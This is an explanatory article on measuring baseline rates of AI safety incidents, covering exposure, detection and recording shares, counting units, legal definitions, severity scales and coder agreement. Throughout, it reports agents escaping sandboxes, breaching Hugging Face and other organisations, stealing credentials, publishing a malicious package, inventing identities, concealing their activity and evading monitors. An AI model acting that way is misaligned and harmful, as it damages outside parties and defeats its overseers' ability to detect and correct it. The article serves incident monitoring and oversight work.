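# Measuring a baseline rate of safety incidents at AI developers before their practices change

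## What a baseline is, and why a list of known incidents is not one

A baseline rate of safety incidents is how often an AI developer's systems, or the processes around them, failed over a stated period before the developer changed its practices. Without it, a developer that changes how it trains, tests or monitors its models cannot show that failures have become rarer. Systematic incident monitoring has helped make aviation, nuclear power and medicine safer, but AI has little of it so far. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) finds no agreement on how to analyse AI incident data or compare it over time.

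Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train large AI models and run them as agents that carry out tasks on a computer with little or no human help. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI software (Fortune, 2026). Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three break-ins by the company's Claude models. Anthropic has since added monitoring, hardened the environments in which it trains and tests models, and set requirements for its testing partners. Judging whether such measures make failures rarer requires knowing how often failures happened before.

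### The terms, in one example

Suppose a developer gives its agents 100,000 tasks in the first quarter of a year. Each attempt at a task is a run, and each run takes place in a sandbox, a closed computer environment that should have no route to the internet. Before it starts counting, the developer writes down that it will count any run in which an agent gets out of the sandbox.

An incident is an event in which an AI system or the process around it fails in a way that harms, or could have harmed, people or systems, under a written definition. If an agent escapes and deletes records on a stranger's server, the incident has done harm. If it escapes and touches nothing, the incident is a near miss, which still counts because it could have caused harm. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that US federal guidance of October 2026 instead defines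 a near miss as an event that did *not* become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Two developers with identical agents could therefore report quite different totals if they used different definitions.

Exposure is the amount of activity in which an incident could have happened, here 100,000 runs. If 40 of those runs contain an incident, the incident rate is 40 divided by 100,000, or 4 per 10,000 runs.

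On 1 April the developer adds training meant to teach its agents to stay inside the sandbox. This is a process change, which means a deliberate change in how a developer trains, tests, monitors, secures or deploys its models. The first-quarter rate becomes the baseline, provided the developer measured it in a way it can repeat. If there are 20 incidents in another 100,000 runs in the second quarter, the rate has halved. If there are 20 incidents in only 50,000 runs, the rate is the same, even though the list of incidents is half as long.

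Mengesha and colleagues offer a template that makes the denominator hard to forget. The analyst must name a subject, an opportunity for harm, a countable event and a timeframe in a single question. For the sandbox example, the question would be "Of the agent runs in a sandbox each quarter, in how many does the agent get out?"

### Four factors behind every count

So far the example has assumed that the developer knows about all 40 incidents. It does not. It has transcripts, the stored records of what its models read, wrote and did, and it has detectors: classifiers, models acting as judges, human readers. Detectors miss things. Then somebody has to enter what they find in the incident register, the developer's own list of incidents it has recognised, and people leave things out. What ends up in the register is therefore a product of four quantities:

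recorded incidents = exposure × true rate × share detected × share recorded

With detectors that find half of the incidents and staff who enter half of what the detectors find, the register for the first quarter contains 100,000 × 0.0004 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10 incidents. (The identity supposes that every entry is a real incident. False alarms would add to the total.)

Mengesha and colleagues use three factors because they treat being observed and being reported as one. That suits their material, which comes largely from public databases of news stories. Inside a company it is useful to separate the two, because they fail for different reasons. A detector may be too weak to pick up an odd network connection, or an engineer may notice the connection, restart the job and tell nobody.

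Now let the register for the second quarter contain 20 incidents instead of 10. Any one of the four factors can have done it.

| What changed | Runs | True incidents per 10,000 runs | Share detected | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first quarter) | 100,000 | 4 | 50% | 50% | 10 |
| The developer ran twice as many tasks | 200,000 | 4 | 50% | 50% | 20 |
| Agents escaped twice as often | 100,000 | 8 | 50% | 50% | 20 |
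| Detectors found every incident | 100,000 | 4 | 100% | 50% | 20 |
| Staff recorded everything detected | 100,000 | 4 | 50% | 100% | 20 |

A register of known incidents can double in length because agents escaped twice as often, because better detectors caught more of the escapes, or because staff reported them more candidly. Only the first means that the agents got worse, and the other two are improvements.

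In practice several factors change at once, and they can have opposite effects on the register. Suppose the new training halves the true rate to 2 per 10,000, while the developer triples its runs and installs a monitor that finds 80% of incidents. The register grows from 10 entries a quarter to 24, even though each run is half as likely to go wrong. If instead the true rate doubles and staff, under pressure, write down only a tenth of what the detectors find, the register shrinks from 10 entries to 4.

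Dividing by exposure takes care of one factor. The first-quarter register then gives a recorded rate of 1 per 10,000 runs, against a true rate of 4. A figure that is wrong by a factor of four can still serve as a baseline, because a comparison between two periods needs only the ratio:

change in recorded rate = change in true rate × change in share detected × change in share recorded

where each "change" is the later value divided by the earlier one. If detectors and staff miss the same share of incidents in both quarters, the last two terms equal one and drop out. Mengesha and colleagues rely on the same property when they prefer trends to absolute numbers: a stable bias does little damage to a trend.

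Developers rarely change their training without also changing their monitoring. A bad incident prompts work on both, as Anthropic's list of measures illustrates. If new training halves the true rate of incidents while new monitors double the share detected, the recorded rate stays the same and hides the improvement.

### What the published lists contain

People outside the company see even less, since a developer publishes only some of what it records. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI released six reports of unexpected model behaviour and a framework for releasing more. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, an incident can qualify under that framework without causing harm or establishing a wider pattern. That rule is sensible for learning from odd cases, but cases that a company picks because they are interesting are poor evidence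 of how often incidents occur. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's own warning that the reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs", where misalignment means behaviour that a model's makers did not intend.

Companies also use judgement in deciding what to leave out. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew its agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI's explanation was that the episode was not a security incident.

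Some incidents are also added to lists months after they happen. Hoefer describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. Anyone who counted Anthropic's July incidents in August would have missed it, and might have thought July had fewer incidents than it did. The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic made public on 9 October. Ghaffary's report, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, gives four types of behaviour and some examples, but no rate.

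The other extreme is a very large count without a usable denominator. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cites unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents. The total combines two companies, internal tests and real use, successful and failed attempts to get round safeguards, and some exercises in which testers were trying to provoke misbehaviour. Her sources put the number of test runs at hundreds of thousands "or more" for a company such as Anthropic. If there were 20,000 incidents, the rate would be one in ten over 200,000 runs but one in a thousand over 20 million. We cannot tell from the available figures which rate is closer to the truth.

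Mills also cites a figure that does have a denominator. In the system card it published with Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that the model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in certain adversarial experiments, which were built so that the model could not solve the task without escaping. Anthropic could repeat the test on its next model, but the result doesn't show how often agents leave their sandboxes in the company's daily work.

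Hoefer reports that in October 2026 the White House told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately, and that three federal agencies opened channels for reporting incidents and near misses. If developers comply, lists of known incidents will probably grow faster in the following months even if the models behave exactly as before.

### The question Congress asked

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 21 other members of Congress tried to get the missing number in a letter they sent to Anthropic on 10 August 2026 (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They asked how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container, such as a sandbox. By this they meant reaching a system without permission, obtaining credentials nobody had issued to it, evading or disabling monitoring, or changing its own permissions. They asked whether each case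 occurred in training, evaluation or internal use, and how many cases Anthropic had disclosed to anyone. They also asked whether Anthropic believed it had found every unauthorised action and, if not, what prevented it from doing so.

Anthropic replied on 24 August. Casar (2026) responded on 2 September that the reply was insufficient and had not addressed the question about the past year. He also complained that Anthropic had not fully specified which period, models and types of evaluation its review of test runs covered, and asked for complete answers by 15 September. This is a critic's account of the reply. No later answer appears to have become public, though Anthropic may have sent one privately.

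The members of Congress had asked for a count. If Anthropic had given one, they would still have needed to know how much it had used its models internally that year, since 200 escapes in a million runs is a rate a thousand times higher than 200 in a billion. Anthropic may also have had no count to give. To produce one, it would have needed a fixed definition of acting outside a container and a search of a year's records from every internal use, including coding and office work.

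The review that Casar asked about comes closer to a rate. Fortune reports that Anthropic went through 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found three incidents, or about 2 per 100,000 runs. The denominator is sensible because it leaves out runs in which the incident could not have happened. But to use this as a baseline, a developer would have to repeat the measurement on similar runs after its practices change, and outsiders could not check that it had done so without the details that Casar found missing. The count of three was also not final, because a later search of transcripts that the first scan had missed found a fourth incident.

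Casar's September letter also gives a real example of the gap between seeing an incident and recording it. Citing OpenAI's own report on the Hugging Face breach, he notes that an internal team had observed unauthorised communication between models as early as late May, but that its significance was not escalated. The company did not treat the behaviour as a warning until much later.

### What a claim of improvement assumes

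A developer that announces an improvement is arguing, at least implicitly, that incidents were less frequent after a change than before it, and that the change therefore made its systems safer. This conclusion follows only if six premises hold. Each needs its own kind of test, described below.

1. The definition stayed the same. If the developer of the example stops counting escapes that did no harm on 1 April, its rate falls on paper and nowhere else.
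2. Exposure was comparable. A hundred thousand runs of office work and a hundred thousand hacking exercises give agents very different openings to fail.
3. Detection was comparable, which has to include recording: detectors found, and staff wrote down, about the same share of the true incidents in both periods.
4. There were enough events. Chance alone can easily turn four incidents in one quarter into two in the next.
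5. Nothing else explains the fall. The developer may have switched to a different model in the same month. Or it may have acted because the first quarter was unusually bad, in which case a more ordinary quarter was likely to follow whatever it did.
6. Nobody bent the figures. The people who define, find and record incidents often work for the company that wants the number to go down, and sometimes for the team whose product is waiting for release.

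If the premises about definition, exposure and detection hold, the two rates are comparable. With enough events, the developer can also rule out luck as the likely explanation for a drop. This shows only that the rate fell, and the developer still needs the fifth premise to credit the process change. Because the developer supplies nearly all the figures, its honesty matters at every step.

A change in practices may have worked even if a premise fails. For example, a company that improves its training and its monitors in the same month may well have safer agents and a longer list of known incidents, because better monitors catch more. But it cannot use that list to prove that its agents are safer.

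## What counts as an incident, and how incidents are counted

A developer can keep its definition of an incident the same across two periods only if it has written the definition down. The definition has to include a boundary (which events count), a unit (whether to count whole events, runs, single actions or victims) and a severity grade (the scale for rating how serious an event is). The choice of unit alone can change the total by a factor of several hundred.

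### Events, runs, actions and victims

Anthropic first found three incidents among its 141,006 evaluation runs, and those incidents involved six runs (Hamit, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Four of the six affected the same company, which shared its name with the fictional target of the test (Help Net Security, *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests*, 2026). The rate is therefore 2.1 per 100,000 runs if Anthropic counts incidents and 4.3 if it counts affected runs. Counting causes would give a total of one, because all three incidents resulted from a misconfiguration that left test machines at Irregular, an outside testing firm, connected to the internet.

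Victims are also hard to count. In one of the three incidents, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic's total of three breached organisations includes only one victim of that package, a security company whose credentials the model stole and then used. Counting affected systems rather than organisations gives at least 17 across the three incidents. In another of the incidents, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 online targets before it broke into one company's application. A rule that counts every action against an outside system would record about 9,000 incidents there, though few people would count them that way.

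*Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports the fourth case. This brings the total to four incidents and at least seven runs, since each incident involves at least one run.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar experience in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute set seven models a hacking challenge and ran it 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. AISI catalogued 19 such actions but declared one security incident, noting that the 19 were not separate incidents. Most came from a single sustained effort by one agent. The rate per 100 runs is about 0.8 counting declared incidents,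 8 counting runs with unsanctioned actions, and 16 counting the actions themselves.

The ten runs were not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. If AISI had wiped those traces between runs, the count might have been lower than ten.

The breach of Hugging Face shows the widest spread in possible counts. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that around 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found the message board they used to coordinate and that 700 joined the attack. Forkast describes the breach as an operation of 17,000 actions. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* reports that the agents also got into four accounts on four other online services, so there were five victims if Hugging Face and each of the other services count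 as one each.

| Case | Events | Runs involved | Actions | Outside parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three incidents | 3 | 6 | 9,000 or more, if each scanned target counts | 3 organisations breached |
| AISI's hacking challenge | 1 | 10 | 19 | None known to have suffered harm |
| Breach of Hugging Face | 1 | About 700, if each agent's attempt is a run | About 17,000 | 5 services |

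The choice of unit can determine whether incidents appear to rise or fall after a process change. Suppose a developer has one breach by a swarm of 700 agents in the first quarter and five separate breaches by single agents in the second, over the same number of runs. Incidents rise fivefold if each breach counts as one incident, but fall by 99% if each agent run involved in a breach counts as one. Both figures are correct, so a developer that chooses the unit after seeing the results can report whichever figure it prefers.

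For a rate per run, the run is also the natural unit for the numerator, since the rate is then the share of runs that contain an incident. Counting events suits investigators, who want to know how many distinct things went wrong, but it requires a rule for grouping them. Anthropic's figures are consistent with grouping by target, and grouping by cause would have given a different total. Actions are the weakest unit because their number depends on how finely an analyst divides a transcript. Creating three fake identities, for example, can be one action or three. The number of victims matters most to people outside the developer, but it depends heavily on how well those victims had defended themselves. A developer can record all four counts for every case with little extra work, provided it names its main unit in advance.

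### Misbehaviour that testers provoke

In the sandbox example, the developer counts any run in which an agent gets out of its sandbox. This definition would miss all ten of AISI's runs, because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and they could reach real people without escaping. A better definition would cover unauthorised effects on outside people or systems, by whatever route.

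Cases in which testers try to make a model misbehave, a practice known as red-teaming, are harder to classify. They are one reason why Mills's report of tens of thousands of incidents is so difficult to interpret. Her sources described steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, including bypassing guardrails, creating message boards, hijacking websites and trying to evade monitors. Mother Jones later presented the behaviour as something the companies facilitate for internal safety testing, although Mills's sources had said that some of it occurred in the real world. Without a breakdown, readers cannot tell whether provoked cases make up most of the total or a small part of it.

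Provoked cases distort a rate because the developer decides how many of them there will be. Suppose an agent escapes in 4 of every 10,000 ordinary runs and in 1.5% of runs in an experiment built to tempt it. The 1.5% is the share that Anthropic published for attempts by Claude Opus 5.5. In the first quarter, the developer does 100,000 ordinary runs and 10,000 tempting ones, and gets 40 + 150 = 190 incidents, or 17 per 10,000 runs. In the second quarter, it does the same number of ordinary runs but only 2,000 tempting ones, and gets 40 + 30 = 70 incidents, or 7 per 10,000. The combined rate drops by 60% because the developer did fewer tempting runs, even though the agent's behavior hasn't changed in either setting.

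Such results do not belong in a count of incidents, though they are still worth having, and the developer can track them as a separate series. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, leaves them out of its catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, similarly excludes behaviour in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" from one of its categories of incident.

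The difficulty is that testers often provoke something close to the behaviour they get. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, with the usual safety filters switched off. OpenAI wanted them to hack, but not to hack a real company. Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the exclusion arguably does not apply, because the test aimed to elicit hacking skill in a controlled environment, not the behaviour that followed. AISI's case is less clear. AISI concedes that its design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its intended scope, but in other runs agents exceeded their scope despite having the instructions they needed.

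A workable rule is to exclude a case only if the testers wrote down beforehand which behaviour they were trying to provoke, and the effects stayed inside the test. Testers must write this down first because almost any embarrassing result can look provoked in hindsight. Under this rule, the break-ins at Hugging Face, the four Anthropic cases and AISI's ten runs count as incidents. Escape attempts in an experiment designed to tempt the model do not count if they affect nothing outside the test.

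The definition of an incident also has to specify when a suspicion becomes one. OpenAI offers outside developers a monitor that reviews their agents' actions. Its documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, explains that a flag shows only that the actions need review. Mills's sources likewise spoke of cases under investigation, and nobody has published how many of those cases reviewers had confirmed. A developer that counts flags in one quarter and confirmed cases in the next will see a steep fall even if the number of actual incidents hasn't changed.

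### What the laws and frameworks count

Lawmakers and companies have drawn the boundary in very different places, mostly for purposes other than measuring a rate.

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to Arnold and Llerena, three of its four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage. The other category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, SB 53 was amended to limit some categories to incidents that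 actually result in harm.

At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Arnold and Llerena had found the question less clear in July, when they went through the deception category element by element. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, though public reports did not show whether they had tried to hide what they did. The test was not designed to elicit deception. Increased catastrophic risk was the hardest element to satisfy, because the breach caused limited financial damage and no injuries. Their main objection is that officials often cannot judge such elements until somebody has investigated, yet reports are meant to provide that information. In response to criticism, the office's spokesperson said that SB 53 is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an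 AI company. That is a fair defence of a legal duty, but the threshold is too high to be useful for measuring a baseline. If the most notorious breach of the year does not count, most developers will record zero incidents both before and after a process change.

From 2027, the state office must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, according to the section of the law that CounselStack reproduces. A company's report to the office must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. It does not have to mention exposure, so the state's totals will be incident counts without the denominator needed to calculate a rate.

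The EU's AI Act also defines a "serious incident" by its consequences. Article 3 covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, which sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm. The takeover of a dormant German wiki by OpenAI's agents doesn't fit cleanly into either category, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The decision whether to count it covers a lot of activity, since the agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a site with about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure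 rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an online monitor that labels news stories as an "AI incident" when harm has occurred and as an "AI hazard" when harm is plausible but has not happened. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) classes reports that a model had deleted users' files and databases as an incident. OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) classes OpenAI's warning that its coming models might pose serious cybersecurity risks as a hazard, although nothing had gone wrong. The hazard category is therefore broader than that of near misses, which require an actual failure. A developer that added hazards to its count would be counting press statements along with failures.

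OpenAI's disclosure framework of 16 September 2026 covers much more than the laws do. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company defines misalignment as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee can flag a case. Investigators put it on one of three tracks: ready for disclosure, with a target of six business days; minor investigation, with a target of 12; and larger investigation, with no fixed timetable. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* adds that senior safety and alignment staff decide whether a case needs further investigation, and that OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators. Adopting those criteria will change the number of published cases even if the rate of incidents stays the same.

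Counting only misalignment also leaves out failures that are not the model's fault. Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been wrongly told in their prompts that they had no internet access. A developer that changes its monitoring and test environments as well as its training needs a definition of an incident that covers both kinds of failure.

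OpenAI keeps several lists of incidents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes an internal incident response plan with a broad scope and definitions suited to operational decisions. Staff check incidents handled under this plan against the narrower legal criteria for outside reporting. A separate cybersecurity plan may cover some of the reportable incidents. The broadest internal list is the best source for a baseline, because the developer can derive narrower counts from it, but nobody can reconstruct the broad count from the published cases. The developer would first have to merge the safety and security lists, or a sandbox escape might be counted twice or not at all.

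The table applies each definition to two of this summer's cases. Only the entry for SB 53 and Hugging Face reflects an official statement. The other entries are interpretations of the definitions' wording.

| Definition | What has to happen | Hugging Face breach | AISI's ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: critical safety incident | Injury, death or mass damage, or deception of the developer that shows increased catastrophic risk | Out | Out |
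| EU AI Act: serious incident | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | Arguable | Out |
| OECD: AI incident | Harm that has occurred | In | Out, but a hazard |
| OpenAI: misalignment | Behaviour at odds with intended goals, instructions or safety constraints | In | In |
| METR: documented incident | An agent acts clearly against its user's intention | In | In |

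### Grading severity

Counting a stray file upload and the Hugging Face breach as one incident each is of limited use, so most schemes also grade incidents by severity. They can base the grade on what happened to the victims or on what the agent did, and the two methods often give different results.

METR scores the agent's conduct in each incident on two scales: overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on the oversight that would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier is for agents that stayed within the bounds of the task. Higher tiers are for agents that subverted routine security or monitoring, and the top tier is for those that resisted an active human investigation or an attempt to shut them down. Claude Opus 4.7 then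 ranks incidents within a tier by how hard the same overreach would have been for a human and how hard the deception would have been to discover reliably. Of METR's 44 incidents so far, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

Those 44 cases can't be used to estimate a rate. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests but included only the ones it thought most interesting, and most of the other cases come from what companies chose to publish. However, a developer could apply the scale to all its cases.

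AISI's worst case would get a very low grade on a scale of harm, because the project's maintainer refused the malicious code and AISI found no resulting damage. It would rank high on METR's scales, because the agent invented identities, pressed a real person to approve the code and, when someone challenged it, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Two of Anthropic's incidents had similar outcomes but differed in how the models behaved. Claude Opus 4.7 and the unreleased research model each broke into one company. The research model stopped once it concluded that the system was real, but Opus 4.7 continued in some runs after working out that the system was probably real.

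Conduct is more informative than harm for judging a change in training, because harm depends heavily on luck and on other people's vigilance. Harm matters more for judging whether the public is safer. A developer can grade both, as long as it keeps the two scores separate so that it is clear which one changed.

Grades create a second boundary when a developer reports only incidents at or above a certain grade. Suppose a developer has 40 incidents, with 30 at grade 1, eight at grade 2 and two at grade 3, and reports only the ten at grade 2 or above. If its reviewers become slightly more lenient and move two borderline cases from grade 2 to grade 1, the published number falls by 20%.

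### Measuring whether coders agree

A definition gives consistent counts only if the people or models who apply it, whom researchers call coders, apply it consistently. In September 2025, news outlets reported on a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. Entries in OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025) show that the OECD's monitor, whose explanations are AI-generated, labelled one article about the study a hazard and another "complementary information".

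A developer can find out how often this happens by having two coders classify the same cases independently. For example, both could read the same 100 transcripts and mark each as an incident or not.

| | B: incident | B: no incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: incident | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| A: no incident | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 90 of the 100, which sounds impressive. But most transcripts are harmless, and two coders who labelled at random would agree on many of them too. Each coder marks 15% of transcripts as incidents. By chance, they would both mark a transcript as an incident 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of the time, and both mark it as harmless 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of the time, for 74.5% agreement in total. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this purpose, measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the coders achieved:

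kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters more as incidents get rarer. If two coders each find one incident in the same 1,000 transcripts, but pick different ones, they agree on 99.8% of transcripts but their kappa is about zero.

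However, two coders with a good kappa can still count different numbers of incidents. Suppose coder A marks 20 of the 100 transcripts as incidents, and coder B marks only 10, all of which A marked too. They again agree on 90 transcripts, and kappa is again about 0.6. But if A codes the first quarter and B the second, the measured incident rate halves with no change in the agents. A developer should therefore compare the coders' totals as well as their kappa, and should not change coders at the same time as the training. Better still, it can give each coder transcripts from both periods, in random order and without dates.

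For severity grades, a weighted version of the agreement statistic penalizes near disagreements less than distant ones. With the usual quadratic weights on a four-grade scale, a one-grade gap is penalized a ninth as much as a three-grade gap.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports one of the few measurements of how well reviewers agree when classifying AI incidents. The tracker uses language models to classify cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. To check the method, two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents using the same reports and instructions. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.31 for severity of harm ("fair" by a common rule of thumb) and 0.56 for risk level under the EU AI Act ("moderate"). The severity figure is based on 100 ratings, because the reviewers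 graded each incident on ten types of harm. The risk-level figure is based on only ten, so one different answer could change it considerably.

This is a small pilot on news reports, which often leave out what a grader needs to know. A developer with full transcripts might do better. But the reviewers graded only incidents the database had already accepted, so the figures do not show how well people agree on whether something is an incident.

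The pilot also tested eight language models against labels the two reviewers had settled on after discussion. On severity, several models agreed with these labels at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, but the reviewers' agreement was only 0.31. On the EU risk level, four of the eight models at first did worse than chance. After the team clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level of agreement on every scale, but this test used the same ten incidents the team had used to write the clarifications. The team plans to keep a separate set of human-reviewed incidents for later checks. Models also differ in consistency. When asked three times about the same incident, Opus 4.6 gave the same rating 94% of the time on average, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so only 69% of the time.

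### Freezing the codebook and recoding old cases

A codebook is the set of written rules that coders follow. To freeze it, the developer gives it a version number and a date before the baseline period starts, and doesn't change it until the comparison is over. It should contain the boundary, the unit, the grades, worked examples (especially borderline ones), and a rule for cases with too little information. If a language model does the coding, the codebook also includes the model's exact version and its prompt.

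The codebook also has to specify which date assigns an incident to a period. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced its first six reports as behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months. The earliest case dated from October 2025, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. A baseline should use the date of the run, because the developer wants to assess the training and monitoring in force on that day.

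Coders' standards drift even when the rules stay the same. A simple way for a developer to check is to mix the same few dozen old cases, unmarked, into the coders' work every quarter. If they grade those cases more leniently than before, their standards have loosened, and the developer can see roughly by how much.

Any codebook soon goes out of date, because agents keep failing in new ways. When a developer revises its rules, it has to apply the new version to the old period too. The MIT team plans to do this with its database. Once it has chosen a new model and new prompts, it will reclassify every report, so that old and new incidents are classified the same way.

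If the new definition is narrower, the developer only has to remove the cases that no longer qualify from its incident register. If it is broader, the developer has to search the original transcripts again, because the register does not include cases that the old rules left out. If OpenAI had decided in September to count episodes like the wiki takeover, it could not have got a comparable figure for the spring from a list of security incidents.

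Searching every transcript again may take too much work, but the developer can use a sample to convert the old baseline to the new definition. Suppose coders apply both codebooks to the same random sample of first-quarter transcripts and find 40 incidents under the old rules and 60 under the new. The developer can then multiply its old baseline by 1.5. This factor is an estimate and holds only for a similar mix of cases, so a second sample from the later period is a useful check. Both methods require the original transcripts. If the developer has deleted them, it must start a new baseline from the day the rules changed.

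## Quality indicators that can stand in for rare incidents

A developer with a fixed codebook and complete transcripts may still have too few severe incidents to learn from. Anthropic's first search found only three, and if a second search of as many runs found one, the drop could easily be due to chance. Looking across companies helps only a little. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security firm counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. He estimates that about half the incidents reached an outside party, or around four per company in four months.

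Managers who need to know this quarter whether their safeguards work can track a quality indicator instead of waiting for more breaches. A quality indicator is a frequent, measurable sign of how well a safety process works. Hospitals, for example, record how often staff clean their hands as well as how many patients catch infections.

A useful indicator has to count events that happen often enough for a change to show up within weeks or months. It needs a clear definition, with a numerator and a denominator. It should be hard to improve without improving safety, because people under pressure tend to find the easy ways first. Someone must also have shown that it rises and falls with the rate of severe incidents. This last condition is the hardest to meet, because testing it requires data on the rare incidents that the indicator is supposed to stand in for.

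Safety engineers call an indicator leading if it measures conditions before a failure, such as hand-cleaning rates, and lagging if it measures past failures, such as infection rates. The same indicator can be both, depending on what one wants to predict. If an agent finds an open internet connection and doesn't use it, that event is a lagging indicator of a badly built sandbox and a leading indicator of a possible breach.

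### Five candidates for an AI developer

| Indicator | Numerator | Denominator | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfigured test environments | Environments with at least one fault on a fixed checklist | Environments checked | Leading |
| Monitoring coverage | Runs that a detector reviewed in full | All runs | Leading |
| Discovery delay | Total days from event to discovery | Incidents discovered | Lagging |
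| Notification delay | Total days from discovery to notification | Affected parties notified | Lagging |
| Overdue corrective actions | Actions due this quarter but unfinished on their original due date | Actions due this quarter | Leading |

Faulty environments are common enough to measure. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of them for problems. At that rate, a developer that checks 1,000 environments will find about 100 faulty ones, and a fall to 50 would be hard to attribute to chance. But Anthropic's figure covers training environments rather than test environments, and it combines tasks that models could cheat on with broken tasks and misconfigured systems. To predict breaches, a developer would want a separate rate for faults that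 open a route to the internet.

The measured fault rate also depends on the people who decide whether a flag is correct. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag, which should make training safer but will also raise the measured rate.

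Overall monitoring coverage can be high even when the riskiest work is unmonitored. If a developer monitors all of its one million internal coding runs but none of the 10,000 runs at outside testing firms, its coverage is 99%. Anthropic had this kind of gap before July. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards, and it identifies third-party evaluations as the largest omission. A developer should therefore report coverage separately for each type of activity.

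It also has to define what monitoring means, and logs that nobody reads should not count as coverage. In a September letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments involved in the July disclosures, and who was responsible for reviewing them.

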